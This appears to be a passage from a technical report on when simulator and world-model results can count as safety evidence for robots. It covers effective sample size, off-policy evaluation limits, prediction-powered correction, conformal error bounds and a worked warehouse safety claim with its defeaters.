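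The model also underestimated the loss from crashes many steps ahead. The game deducts 100 points for a crash. When the model received the observation of a recorded crash, it predicted a loss of about 80 points. When it had to predict the same crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. This also happened in runs that didn't collapse, so it doesn't explain the collapses, but a safety engineer should worry about any simulator that predicts smaller losses for the same accident when it is further ahead. LunarLander is a small game, and each score is an average of only 20 episodes. Still, Smolyanskiy and Shock have good grounds for concluding that developers in this setting must test the planner in closed loop.

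### How much evidence a long log contains

A long log can contain very little evidence about long-run behaviour. The ANYmal recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of walking in ten episodes. A long test uses 400 rows, 32 as history and 368 to predict, so each episode provides two separate trajectories, for a total of 20. Even if none of the 20 includes a fall, they show with 95 percent confidence only that falls occur in fewer than about 14 percent of such trajectories.

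Overlapping windows can hide this shortage. At one stage, Singh counted 3,200 trajectories that came from only 4 independent ones. The worst 5 percent of the 3,200 accounted for 92.6 percent of the total error, and that share came entirely from two short stretches of the recording that appeared repeatedly. Singh withdrew several claims after mistakes like this.

Statisticians describe the problem with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent samples that would estimate an average equally well. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of $\rho$, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step, then

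$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.99$, this gives an effective sample size of about 50. If 50 independent trials produced no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6 percent. Treating all 10,000 samples as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 0.03 percent.

Some processes forget even more slowly. The *Hurst exponent* $H$ describes how slowly correlations fade, from 0.5 for independent samples to nearly 1 for extremely persistent ones. For large samples,

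$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n^{\,2-2H}.$$

When $H = 0.9$, 10,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 6. Doubling the length of the log raises this by only 15 percent, so doubling the effective sample size takes a log 32 times as long.

Checking only neighbouring samples would miss this. In the standard model of such a process, the correlation between neighbours is 0.74, lower than in the previous example. An engineer who put 0.74 into the first formula would get an effective sample size of about 1,500 instead of 6. These values are illustrative, and developers would have to measure how quickly correlations fade for their own robots.

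Long histories are also too numerous to test one by one. If a result depends on the last $\ell$ observations and each can take $d$ values, there are $d^\ell$ possible histories. If the parcel arm chose between two speeds by coin toss every minute, an hour would have $2^{60}$ possible speed histories, about a billion billion. Sharan and colleagues show that, under a plausible assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can in general avoid needing data that grows exponentially with $\ell$.

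Physical knowledge can greatly reduce that number. The pads' temperature probably depends on the average speed over the hour, not the exact sequence. But if a coin toss sets the speed each minute, the arm will nearly always spend close to half of each hour at each speed. The pads will stay lukewarm, and the log will contain almost no examples of a hot gripper. Engineers therefore have to vary actions over periods as long as the effects they want to find.

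### When logs cannot rank two policies

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. A developer who wants to rank new software from old logs is doing exactly this. Two recent papers prove that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon when part of the state is hidden, even if the logs pass several standard quality checks. They address a case that Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, had left open. (A POMDP is a decision process in which the observations don't reveal the full state.)

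*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) describes a robot in one of two corridors that look the same to it. At each step, the robot can continue in its corridor or pass through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. It succeeds 25 percent of the time if it ends in the upper corridor and 75 percent if it ends in the lower. The only unknown is which corridor it enters if its first action is to continue.

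A policy that always continues therefore succeeds either 25 or 75 percent of the time. A policy that starts by choosing a gate at random and then continues succeeds 50 percent of the time in either case. To rank the two policies, an engineer has to find out which case holds, but a gate anywhere in a logged run erases the evidence. Under Jajoo's behaviour policy, the share of $H$-step runs without a gate is $\tfrac{1}{3}(\tfrac{2}{3})^{H-2}$. The table shows how many logged runs the best possible method needs to rank the policies correctly 90 percent of the time.

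| Steps per run | Share of informative runs | Logged runs needed | Expected informative runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 43 | 6 |
| 12 | 0.6% | 1,110 | 6 |
| 24 | 0.004% | 143,982 | 6 |

About six informative runs are enough at any horizon, but such runs become rarer in the log as the horizon grows. If the engineer can run the new policy itself, seven runs are enough at any horizon, although each run takes longer when the horizon is longer.

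The log otherwise looks sound. Every action has at least a one-in-six chance at every step, and after the first step the robot is in each corridor at least a third of the time. The behaviour policy also tends to choose the same gate again, so its later actions reveal the robot's current corridor. The log therefore passes a standard test of whether later records reveal the hidden state, even though those records don't reveal the effect of the robot's first action.

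Maintenance could have the same effect on a real robot. Suppose that working fast may crack a bearing, which then fails weeks later, but technicians replaced the bearing every few days in nearly all the logged runs. If the new policy comes with a longer maintenance interval, thousands of runs without a failure provide almost no evidence about whether the bearing will fail under that policy.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing After Overwriting*, prove an even steeper bound, in which the number of logged runs needed grows as $4^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. Their example has two possible worlds. With 50,000 logged runs of 10 steps, any method's estimate of the success rate will be off by more than 12.5 percentage points at least three times in eight in one of those worlds. With runs of 20 steps, the same is true even with 50 billion runs.

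These are worst cases that the researchers constructed, and they don't show that ordinary robot logs are this uninformative. They do show that a developer can't assume a log is good enough because it covers every action and every state. Several further assumptions avoid the exponential cost:

- **The behaviour policy has no memory.** Luo and colleagues note that Zhang and Jiang's method needs only a moderate amount of data if the logged actions depend on the current observation alone and the log meets conditions on coverage and hidden states. Human operators rarely qualify, because they slow down after a mistake or hurry when they are behind.
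- **The system forgets.** *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) assumes a limit on how long the past matters and enough overlap between the old and new policies. An engineer can then weight each outcome by how likely the new policy was to take the same recent actions, and ignore older ones. The estimate improves with more data, but more slowly than an ordinary average, and no method can do better in general.
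- **Someone measures the hidden state in time.** In Jajoo's example, four logged runs are enough if the robot's corridor is visible just after the first step. Luo and colleagues add a warning about sensors with an unknown bias. Readings taken before a reset don't help enough by themselves, but the exponential cost disappears if engineers also take readings after a reset, when they know what the sensor should show.

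For the bearing, the last option means measuring cracks before each replacement and checking the sensor on new bearings. This takes much less work than collecting billions of runs, but someone has to think of looking for cracks first.

### Making long-run claims testable

The simplest remedy is to make a claim about a shorter period. A developer who has tested the parcel arm only from a cold start could claim a low drop rate for the first half hour and require a cooling break after that. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues similarly gave their arm scheduled rests. The safety case then needs evidence that the break is long enough and that the robot takes it. However, sixteen successful half-hour tests from a cold start don't support a claim about an eight-hour shift.

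Engineers can connect short tests by checking the simulator at the boundaries between stages. If they measure the pad temperature at the start of each hour, they can test the simulator one hour at a time. The simulator must predict both the drop rate during the hour and the temperature at the end of it. Hot or cool pads and fast or slow work give four cases to test, instead of the 256 possible speed sequences over eight hours. The simulator can then chain the hours together, although errors in the predicted temperature will still accumulate.

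This works only if the measurement captures everything that matters later. One way to check is to compare hours that begin at the same temperature but follow different histories. If the drop rates differ, something else is carrying over, such as worn rubber. Measuring on a schedule is also better than waiting for a warning. Singh corrected simulated rollouts with the true state and found that corrections triggered by an automatic check left 10 percent more error than the same number made at fixed intervals.

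Long trials of the policy itself are the most direct evidence, and they need relatively few cycles if the effect is large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between drop rates of 2 and 0.2 percent, engineers need about 530 cycles at each speed. If the arm completes 600 cycles an hour at high speed and 300 at low speed, two hours of fast work and three of slow work are enough, including an hour to warm up or cool down before each count begins. Engineers should repeat the trial on several days because all the cycles in one session share the same weather and set of pads.

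Slower effects take much more robot time to test. If a fault appears after 1,000 hours, seven full-length runs take 7,000 robot hours, or about six weeks with seven robots. Those runs could reveal a fault that ruins half of all runs, but not one that injures someone once in a million hours. Parikh and colleagues suggest trying the alternative action at random on a sample of machines for a period fixed in advance, while the rest continue as before. This limits the harm if the alternative is worse. They prefer it to continuous experiments across the fleet when mistakes are serious and there may have been no change. For dangerous actions, even a small sample of robots may need a closed test area.

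Engineers can decide how long a test should be by measuring how long past actions affect the system. They give a robot two different histories, such as an hour of fast work and an hour of slow work, then have it do the same work after each and record how long the results differ. If the difference shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 20 minutes, about 5 percent of it remains after an hour. Tests should then include at least an hour of realistic history, and runs should start at least an hour apart to count as nearly independent. The measurement also gives some support to the assumption that old actions no longer matter.

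The measurement can miss small effects that last much longer, and it gives no useful limit for permanent damage. Rest cools a gripper but doesn't restore worn rubber. For wear, the developer has to measure the damage directly, replace the part at intervals the trials have covered, or run some robots for the full period the claim covers.

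## How can results from an imperfect simulator count as safety evidence?

A developer can use results from a flawed simulator after measuring its errors against a real robot and correcting for them. This works well for common outcomes, such as passing too close to a worker, if the simulator tends to predict them on the same runs where they happen on the real robot. It helps little with injuries that happen once in millions of hours. For those, a safety case needs to make narrower claims and state clearly when the simulator's results do not count.

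### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the warehouse robot passes within half a metre of a worker. In 20,000 simulated trips, it does so on 7 percent. The developer then makes another 200 trips both in reality and in simulation, with the same route, load and worker. The robot comes that close on 20 of the real trips and 12 of the simulated ones, so the simulator's rate is 4 percentage points too low. The corrected estimate is 7 + 4 = 11 percent.

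Let $Y_i$ be the real result of paired trip $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, and let $f'_j$ be the result of additional simulated trip $j$. The estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference* and the average difference the *rectifier*. The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is, as long as both sets of trips are random samples of the conditions in real use.

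More simulation shrinks only the first part of the variance. In the example, suppose 10 near misses occurred in both the real and simulated versions of a trip, 10 only in reality, and 2 only in simulation. The corrected estimate then has a 95 percent margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the 200 real trips alone. The 20,000 simulated trips alone would give a margin of only 0.4 points, but their estimate would probably be wrong.

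If the simulated and real results often disagree, the correction can add more noise than it removes. The method of *control variates* avoids this by multiplying every simulated result by a weight $\beta$. With unlimited simulation, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-\beta f)}{n} = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\beta\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \beta^2\sigma_f^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. (This correlation compares individual runs of one policy, while the ones in the ranking studies compared the average scores of several policies.) The best weight is $\beta = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, which gives

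$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}.$$

The variance therefore falls by the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls by 64 percent, so 60 paired runs give the same precision as about 167 real runs alone. At 0.3, it falls by 9 percent, and 60 paired runs match about 66 real runs. Without the weight, using the simulator at a correlation of 0.3 would raise the variance 40 percent above that of real runs alone, if real and simulated results vary equally.

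### How much real testing this has saved

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the unweighted correction on a robot arm and named their method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. Each policy tried to pick up every object from five positions, both in reality and in simulation. They also ran the policies in simulation on up to 2,100 other objects. To find out what a developer with a smaller budget would learn, they repeatedly drew 60 pairs of real and simulated results at random and calculated a 90 percent confidence interval for the policy's average score.

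One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7, and 700 extra simulated objects reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. SureSim needed over 25 percent fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval that narrow from real trials alone. For π0, a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent.

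These savings are smaller than the variance formula suggests, since a correlation of 0.7 should roughly halve the variance. One likely reason is that SureSim's intervals are wider because their coverage is guaranteed for any number of runs.

When Badithela and colleagues tested π0 in only the three easiest positions, the correlation between simulated and real scores fell to −0.05 and SureSim saved no real-world trials. The policy's average real score there was 0.98, so there was very little variation for the simulator to predict. This is probably their most relevant result for a safety case, because a robot that is ready for use should rarely fail.

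The extra simulated objects also came from a different collection. π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, which lowered the corrected estimate by about 5 points. This adjustment is right if the extra objects represent what the robot will handle, but wrong if the second collection just happened to be harder.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from NVIDIA, tested the weighted version on self-driving cars. It paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated copies and added 781 drives in simulation only. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83 percent. Without a simulator, matching that precision would have taken 807 real drives. The reduction is $\rho^2 k/(k+n)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation,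 $n$ is the number of paired drives and $k$ is the number of additional simulated drives, so it would have reached 99 percent with unlimited simulation.

The correlation was probably so high largely because the simulator rebuilt each drive from its recording, so a real drive through heavy traffic became a simulated drive through the same traffic. The researchers also tested how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed. There the correlation was 0.07, and the estimate's variance hardly changed. They then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but it left fewer pairs for the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6 percent.

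A developer can't easily prove that a new simulator has a higher correlation than an old one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.8 by Fisher's method takes about 300 pairs for each simulator.

### Comparing two policies

These corrections estimate one policy's average result. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which presents statistical tests for comparing robot policies, points out that existing methods for combining real and simulated tests do not address comparisons. In principle, a developer could apply the same formula to the difference between two policies' results, starting both policies from the same situation in reality and in simulation. $Y$ would be the real difference and $f$ the simulated one.

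The relevant correlation is then between these differences, and it can be close to zero even if each policy's own correlation is 0.99. Suppose the closest distance to another car varies from 2 to 30 metres between scenes, but two versions of the software typically differ by 20 centimetres in the same scene. A simulator that copies the traffic accurately would have an excellent correlation for each version, but it might be no better than chance at predicting which version stays further away.

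### When runs cannot be paired

Pairing takes effort, and sometimes nobody can recreate the real starting conditions. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe a method that needs no pairs. For each possible failure rate $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against $m$ before every real run. The run then multiplies the gambler's money by

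$$1 + \lambda\,(y - m),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the stake. If $m$ is the true rate, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent. When the gambler does reach 20 units, the developer can rule out $m$ with 95 percent confidence.

The simulators only help to choose the stakes. Before each bet, the method gives more weight to the simulators that have best matched the real results so far. A poor simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the guarantee still holds. It also holds whenever the developer chooses to stop testing. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from other methods, and about a third narrower with 30 real runs or fewer.

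### Why rare harm resists correction

A robot that fails at rate $p$ gets through 60 runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^{60}$. This is 5 percent when $p$ is 4.9 percent, so 60 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 20. Betting gives the same limit. The largest stake that the rules allow multiplies the gambler's money by $1/(1-m)$ after each clean run, so the money reaches 20 units after 60 clean runs only if $m$ is at least 4.9 percent.

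The formula for paired runs can hide this. If the simulated robot also had no failures in those 60 runs, every difference is zero, so the correction and its estimated variance are zero too. If a billion simulated runs then gave a failure rate of one in a million, the corrected estimate would also be one in a million, with almost no margin of error. But if the real robot has a fault that is missing from the simulator and causes a failure in 1 run in 50, there is a 30 percent chance that none of the 60 pairs would reveal it. Supporting a rate of one in a million this way would take about 3 million pairs without a disagreement.

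Badithela and colleagues criticise the NVIDIA method for a related weakness. It estimates the variance from the data, and with few runs that estimate can be too low. When they tested the method with a second simulator standing in for the real world, its intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than the stated rate. Luo, Yang and colleagues say that their own method covers averages and may not address concerns about rare, severe outcomes.

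Even an unusually good simulator would not remove the need for millions of hours of real testing. If a simulator has the right injury rate and injuries are rare, the correlation between simulated and real injuries is roughly the share of real injuries that the simulator reproduces on the same run. If that share is 80 percent, comparing a version that causes one injury per million hours with a version that causes two would still take almost 9 million real hours with each, compared with 24 million without the simulator.

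A more helpful approach is to split the rate into how often a dangerous situation arises and how often it ends in harm. In the washing bay example, a worker steps out in front of the robot on 10 trips in every million. If engineers stage that encounter 60 times with a dummy and nothing harmful happens, the chance of harm per encounter is below about 5 percent. The rate of such injuries is then below 0.5 per million trips. Showing this without staged encounters would take about 6 million trips without an injury. The limit applies only to the washing bay, doesn't account for dangers that nobody has listed, and depends on the figure of 10 per million being right.

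DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method in which engineers first find the conditions where failures are likely, then run many simulations under those conditions and some under ordinary ones. They weight each result by how likely its conditions are in normal use. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate with far fewer runs than ordinary sampling needs. DNV says the limit depends on the simulator being realistic enough and on the assumed operating conditions.

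### Putting a limit on the simulator's error

Engineers can also put a bound on the simulator's error. Suppose they measure 19 real stops and record how far each stopping distance is from the simulated one. If the next stop is a random draw from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the largest of the first 19. If that largest error was 12 centimetres, the engineers can add 12 centimetres to the simulated stopping distance.

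This method is called *conformal prediction*. In general, with $n$ measured errors sorted from smallest to largest and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the limit is the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The method requires no assumption about how the simulator works, but a limit that fails only once in a million stops would require 999,999 measured stops.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all conditions. If 4 percent of stops are on wet floors, a 95 percent limit can fail on every wet-floor stop and still meet the guarantee.

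*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies the method to whole runs by recording the largest error in each run. These are errors in a robot's estimate of its own state, but engineers could treat a simulator's errors the same way. Measuring them requires knowing the true state during calibration, including anything the robot can't normally observe. The calibration runs and future runs must also come from the same closed-loop process, so a new policy invalidates the limit.

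*Quantile curves* describe the full range of a simulator's errors. Engineers measure the error in many situations and plot, for example, the size that 50, 90 or 99 percent of situations stay below. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* shows how to estimate such a curve without assumptions about the simulator, using language models that simulate people's answers to opinion surveys as an example. Applying the method to robots seems straightforward, but the data would have to come from paired trials. A third method, in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), calculates a separate error limit for each state and command, so a developer could allow a larger error for hard braking than for gentle driving.

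All these methods assume in some way that future cases will resemble the sampled ones. If that assumption is false, the methods can fail without anyone noticing. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) describes tests of a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image. The researchers set the network's error limits on synthetic images, then tested it on real ones. On up to 43.5 percent of the real images, the network gave a normal-looking range of answers that didn't include the true one.

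They reduced this to at most 3.3 percent by making the synthetic images look more like real ones before setting the limits. This restored the promised reliability at levels up to 90 percent. It worked because the errors came from how the images looked, while the spacecraft's geometry was already correct. Changing how a simulated warehouse floor looks would not make the robot's braking more accurate.

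### A ladder of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models that generate video. A model must pass each level before moving to the next, and the more levels it passes, the stronger the claims about a policy that its results can support.

| Level | What the developer must show | What the simulator's verdicts can support |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video is realistic and stable | Nothing about safety |
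| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts | Only that the simulated world responds to the policy |
| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and a stated horizon, and the simulator detects and refuses other cases | Claims within those conditions |
| L3: failure-attributable | A reliable way to tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure | Explanations of failures (verdicts outside the envelope still don't count) |
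| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated and real results correlate within the envelope | Use as safety evidence, within the envelope |

The researchers describe the ladder as "prescriptive rather than empirical". They measured Vista and Epona only on L0, L1 and the horizon part of L2. Nobody has yet applied L3 or L4 to those models, and L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce. The researchers have not tested whether the levels are in the right order or whether passing all five is enough.

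The ladder is still useful because a developer has to say which level each piece of evidence reaches, but a safety case needs stricter requirements at L4 and L2. The correlation at L4 can be high even when the ranking is wrong, as in SIMPLER's drawer-opening task, so L4 should also require correct rankings of the actions that matter most. Refusal at L2 relies on detecting unfamiliar inputs, but clear water on a warehouse floor doesn't make the camera image unfamiliar. The envelope therefore has to include hidden states, and there has to be a way to measure them.

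### A sample claim for the warehouse robot

The following claim shows how these pieces could fit together. All its numbers are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To decide whether release 8 of the software should brake or turn when a worker steps out in front of the robot |
| Claim | Within the envelope, the simulator correctly ranks braking and turning by the harm they cause to the worker |
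| Validity envelope | Level concrete on which the robot slows by 0.5 to 2 metres per second every second; speeds up to 2 metres a second; loads up to 100 kilograms; one adult, 1 to 4 metres ahead; a brake test within the last minute |
| Horizon | 10 seconds from the worker's first step, at any time in an eight-hour shift |
| Ranking evidence | 60 situations, a random sample from the warehouse's encounters; engineers staged each with a dummy and tried both actions five times, making 600 real runs; one action was clearly safer in 52 situations, and the simulator agreed in all 52 |
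| Refusal | The simulator gives no verdict if the brake test is missing or out of range, if it detects a second person, or if the policy commands an untested manoeuvre; it refused all 60 staged cases outside the envelope |

When the simulator refuses to evaluate an encounter, the developer must count that encounter as unproven, not as safe, and report how often this happens. If the simulator refuses the hardest tenth of encounters, the results from the rest will overstate the robot's safety.

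The claim doesn't include an injury rate because 600 runs are too few to give a useful estimate. The ranking evidence is also limited: even with 52 correct rankings out of 52, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 5.6 percent of clear situations. Those could be the most dangerous ones, so the developer should add tests wherever a wrong choice would cause severe injury.

### Reasons the claim could fail

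Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety argument a *defeater*, and often write it as a sentence beginning with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts examples from published safety arguments into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, changes in the operating environment and weaknesses in the evidence. One of the fallacies is arguing from ignorance, such as treating a battery as healthy because it has never had a fault.

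For the sample claim, an assessor should raise at least these defeaters:

- **Unless the floor changes after the brake test.** A puddle between the robot and the worker would make the last test misleading. The developer could test whether a moisture sensor on the front of the robot detects it in time.
- **Unless a person reacts differently from a dummy.** A worker may jump back, or into the side aisle that the robot is turning into.
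- **Unless the developer tuned the simulator on the same 60 situations.** Its agreement with them would then be weak evidence about others, so the assessor should ask for situations that the developers of the simulator never saw.
- **Unless the runs share a hidden cause.** *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared set-up, operator or period of continuous operation can make trials correlated. If all 600 runs used one robot with new brakes, the effective sample size for worn brakes is zero.
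- **Unless the harm measure leaves something out.** A sensor in the dummy's chest may miss a crate that lands on its foot.
- **Unless the warehouse has changed.** New racks could make workers appear closer to the robot than they did in the logged encounters.

Some of these defeaters call for another test. The one about human reactions is harder to remove, because nobody can safely repeat the trials with a real person. The developer can study how people move when a slow robot approaches behind a barrier, simulate a range of reactions and check whether the ranking of actions stays the same. The safety case should state any doubt that remains.

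*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. The record includes who raised the defeater and how, the system version, the conditions in which it applies, the response, the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question. The researchers tried the cards on two case studies but have not tested them with users. The list of events seems the most valuable part, because robot software changes often.

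### What to repeat after a change

A developer who changes the policy can't reuse the old statistical correction for the simulator's error, even if the simulator is the same. The rectifier measures that error for one policy on one task, and Badithela and colleagues note that its variance depends on both. *Physical AI* adds that changing how often the robot acts, or how many past observations it uses, also changes the system under test, though developers might treat these as minor settings.

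Evidence about individual actions stays valid longer. In the 600 staged runs, engineers imposed each action, so the results don't depend on which policy would have chosen it. They still apply to a new policy that brakes and turns in the same way and behaves similarly for the rest of the 10 seconds.

When the simulator changes, engineers can reuse the real run from each pair and repeat only the simulated one. This is often practical for every update, and it is necessary even after a small one, as Singh's results with briefly retrained simulators show. But if engineers used the old real runs to improve the new simulator, they need new real runs to test it.

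| Change | What still stands | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, control rate or observation history | Checks of the simulator's code and physics; rankings of manoeuvres that the robot carries out in the same way | Paired runs behind any corrected rate; error limits for whole rollouts; the check that the policy stays within the envelope |
| New or retrained simulator | Real results from earlier paired runs | All simulated runs, corrections, error limits and refusal tests; some real runs if engineers tuned the simulator on the old ones |
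| New brakes, tyres or sensors | Checks of the code | Real measurements of the changed part, and the paired runs that it affects |
| New warehouse or layout | Rankings in situations that are still within the envelope | The frequency of each situation; floor measurements; real trials of anything outside the old envelope |
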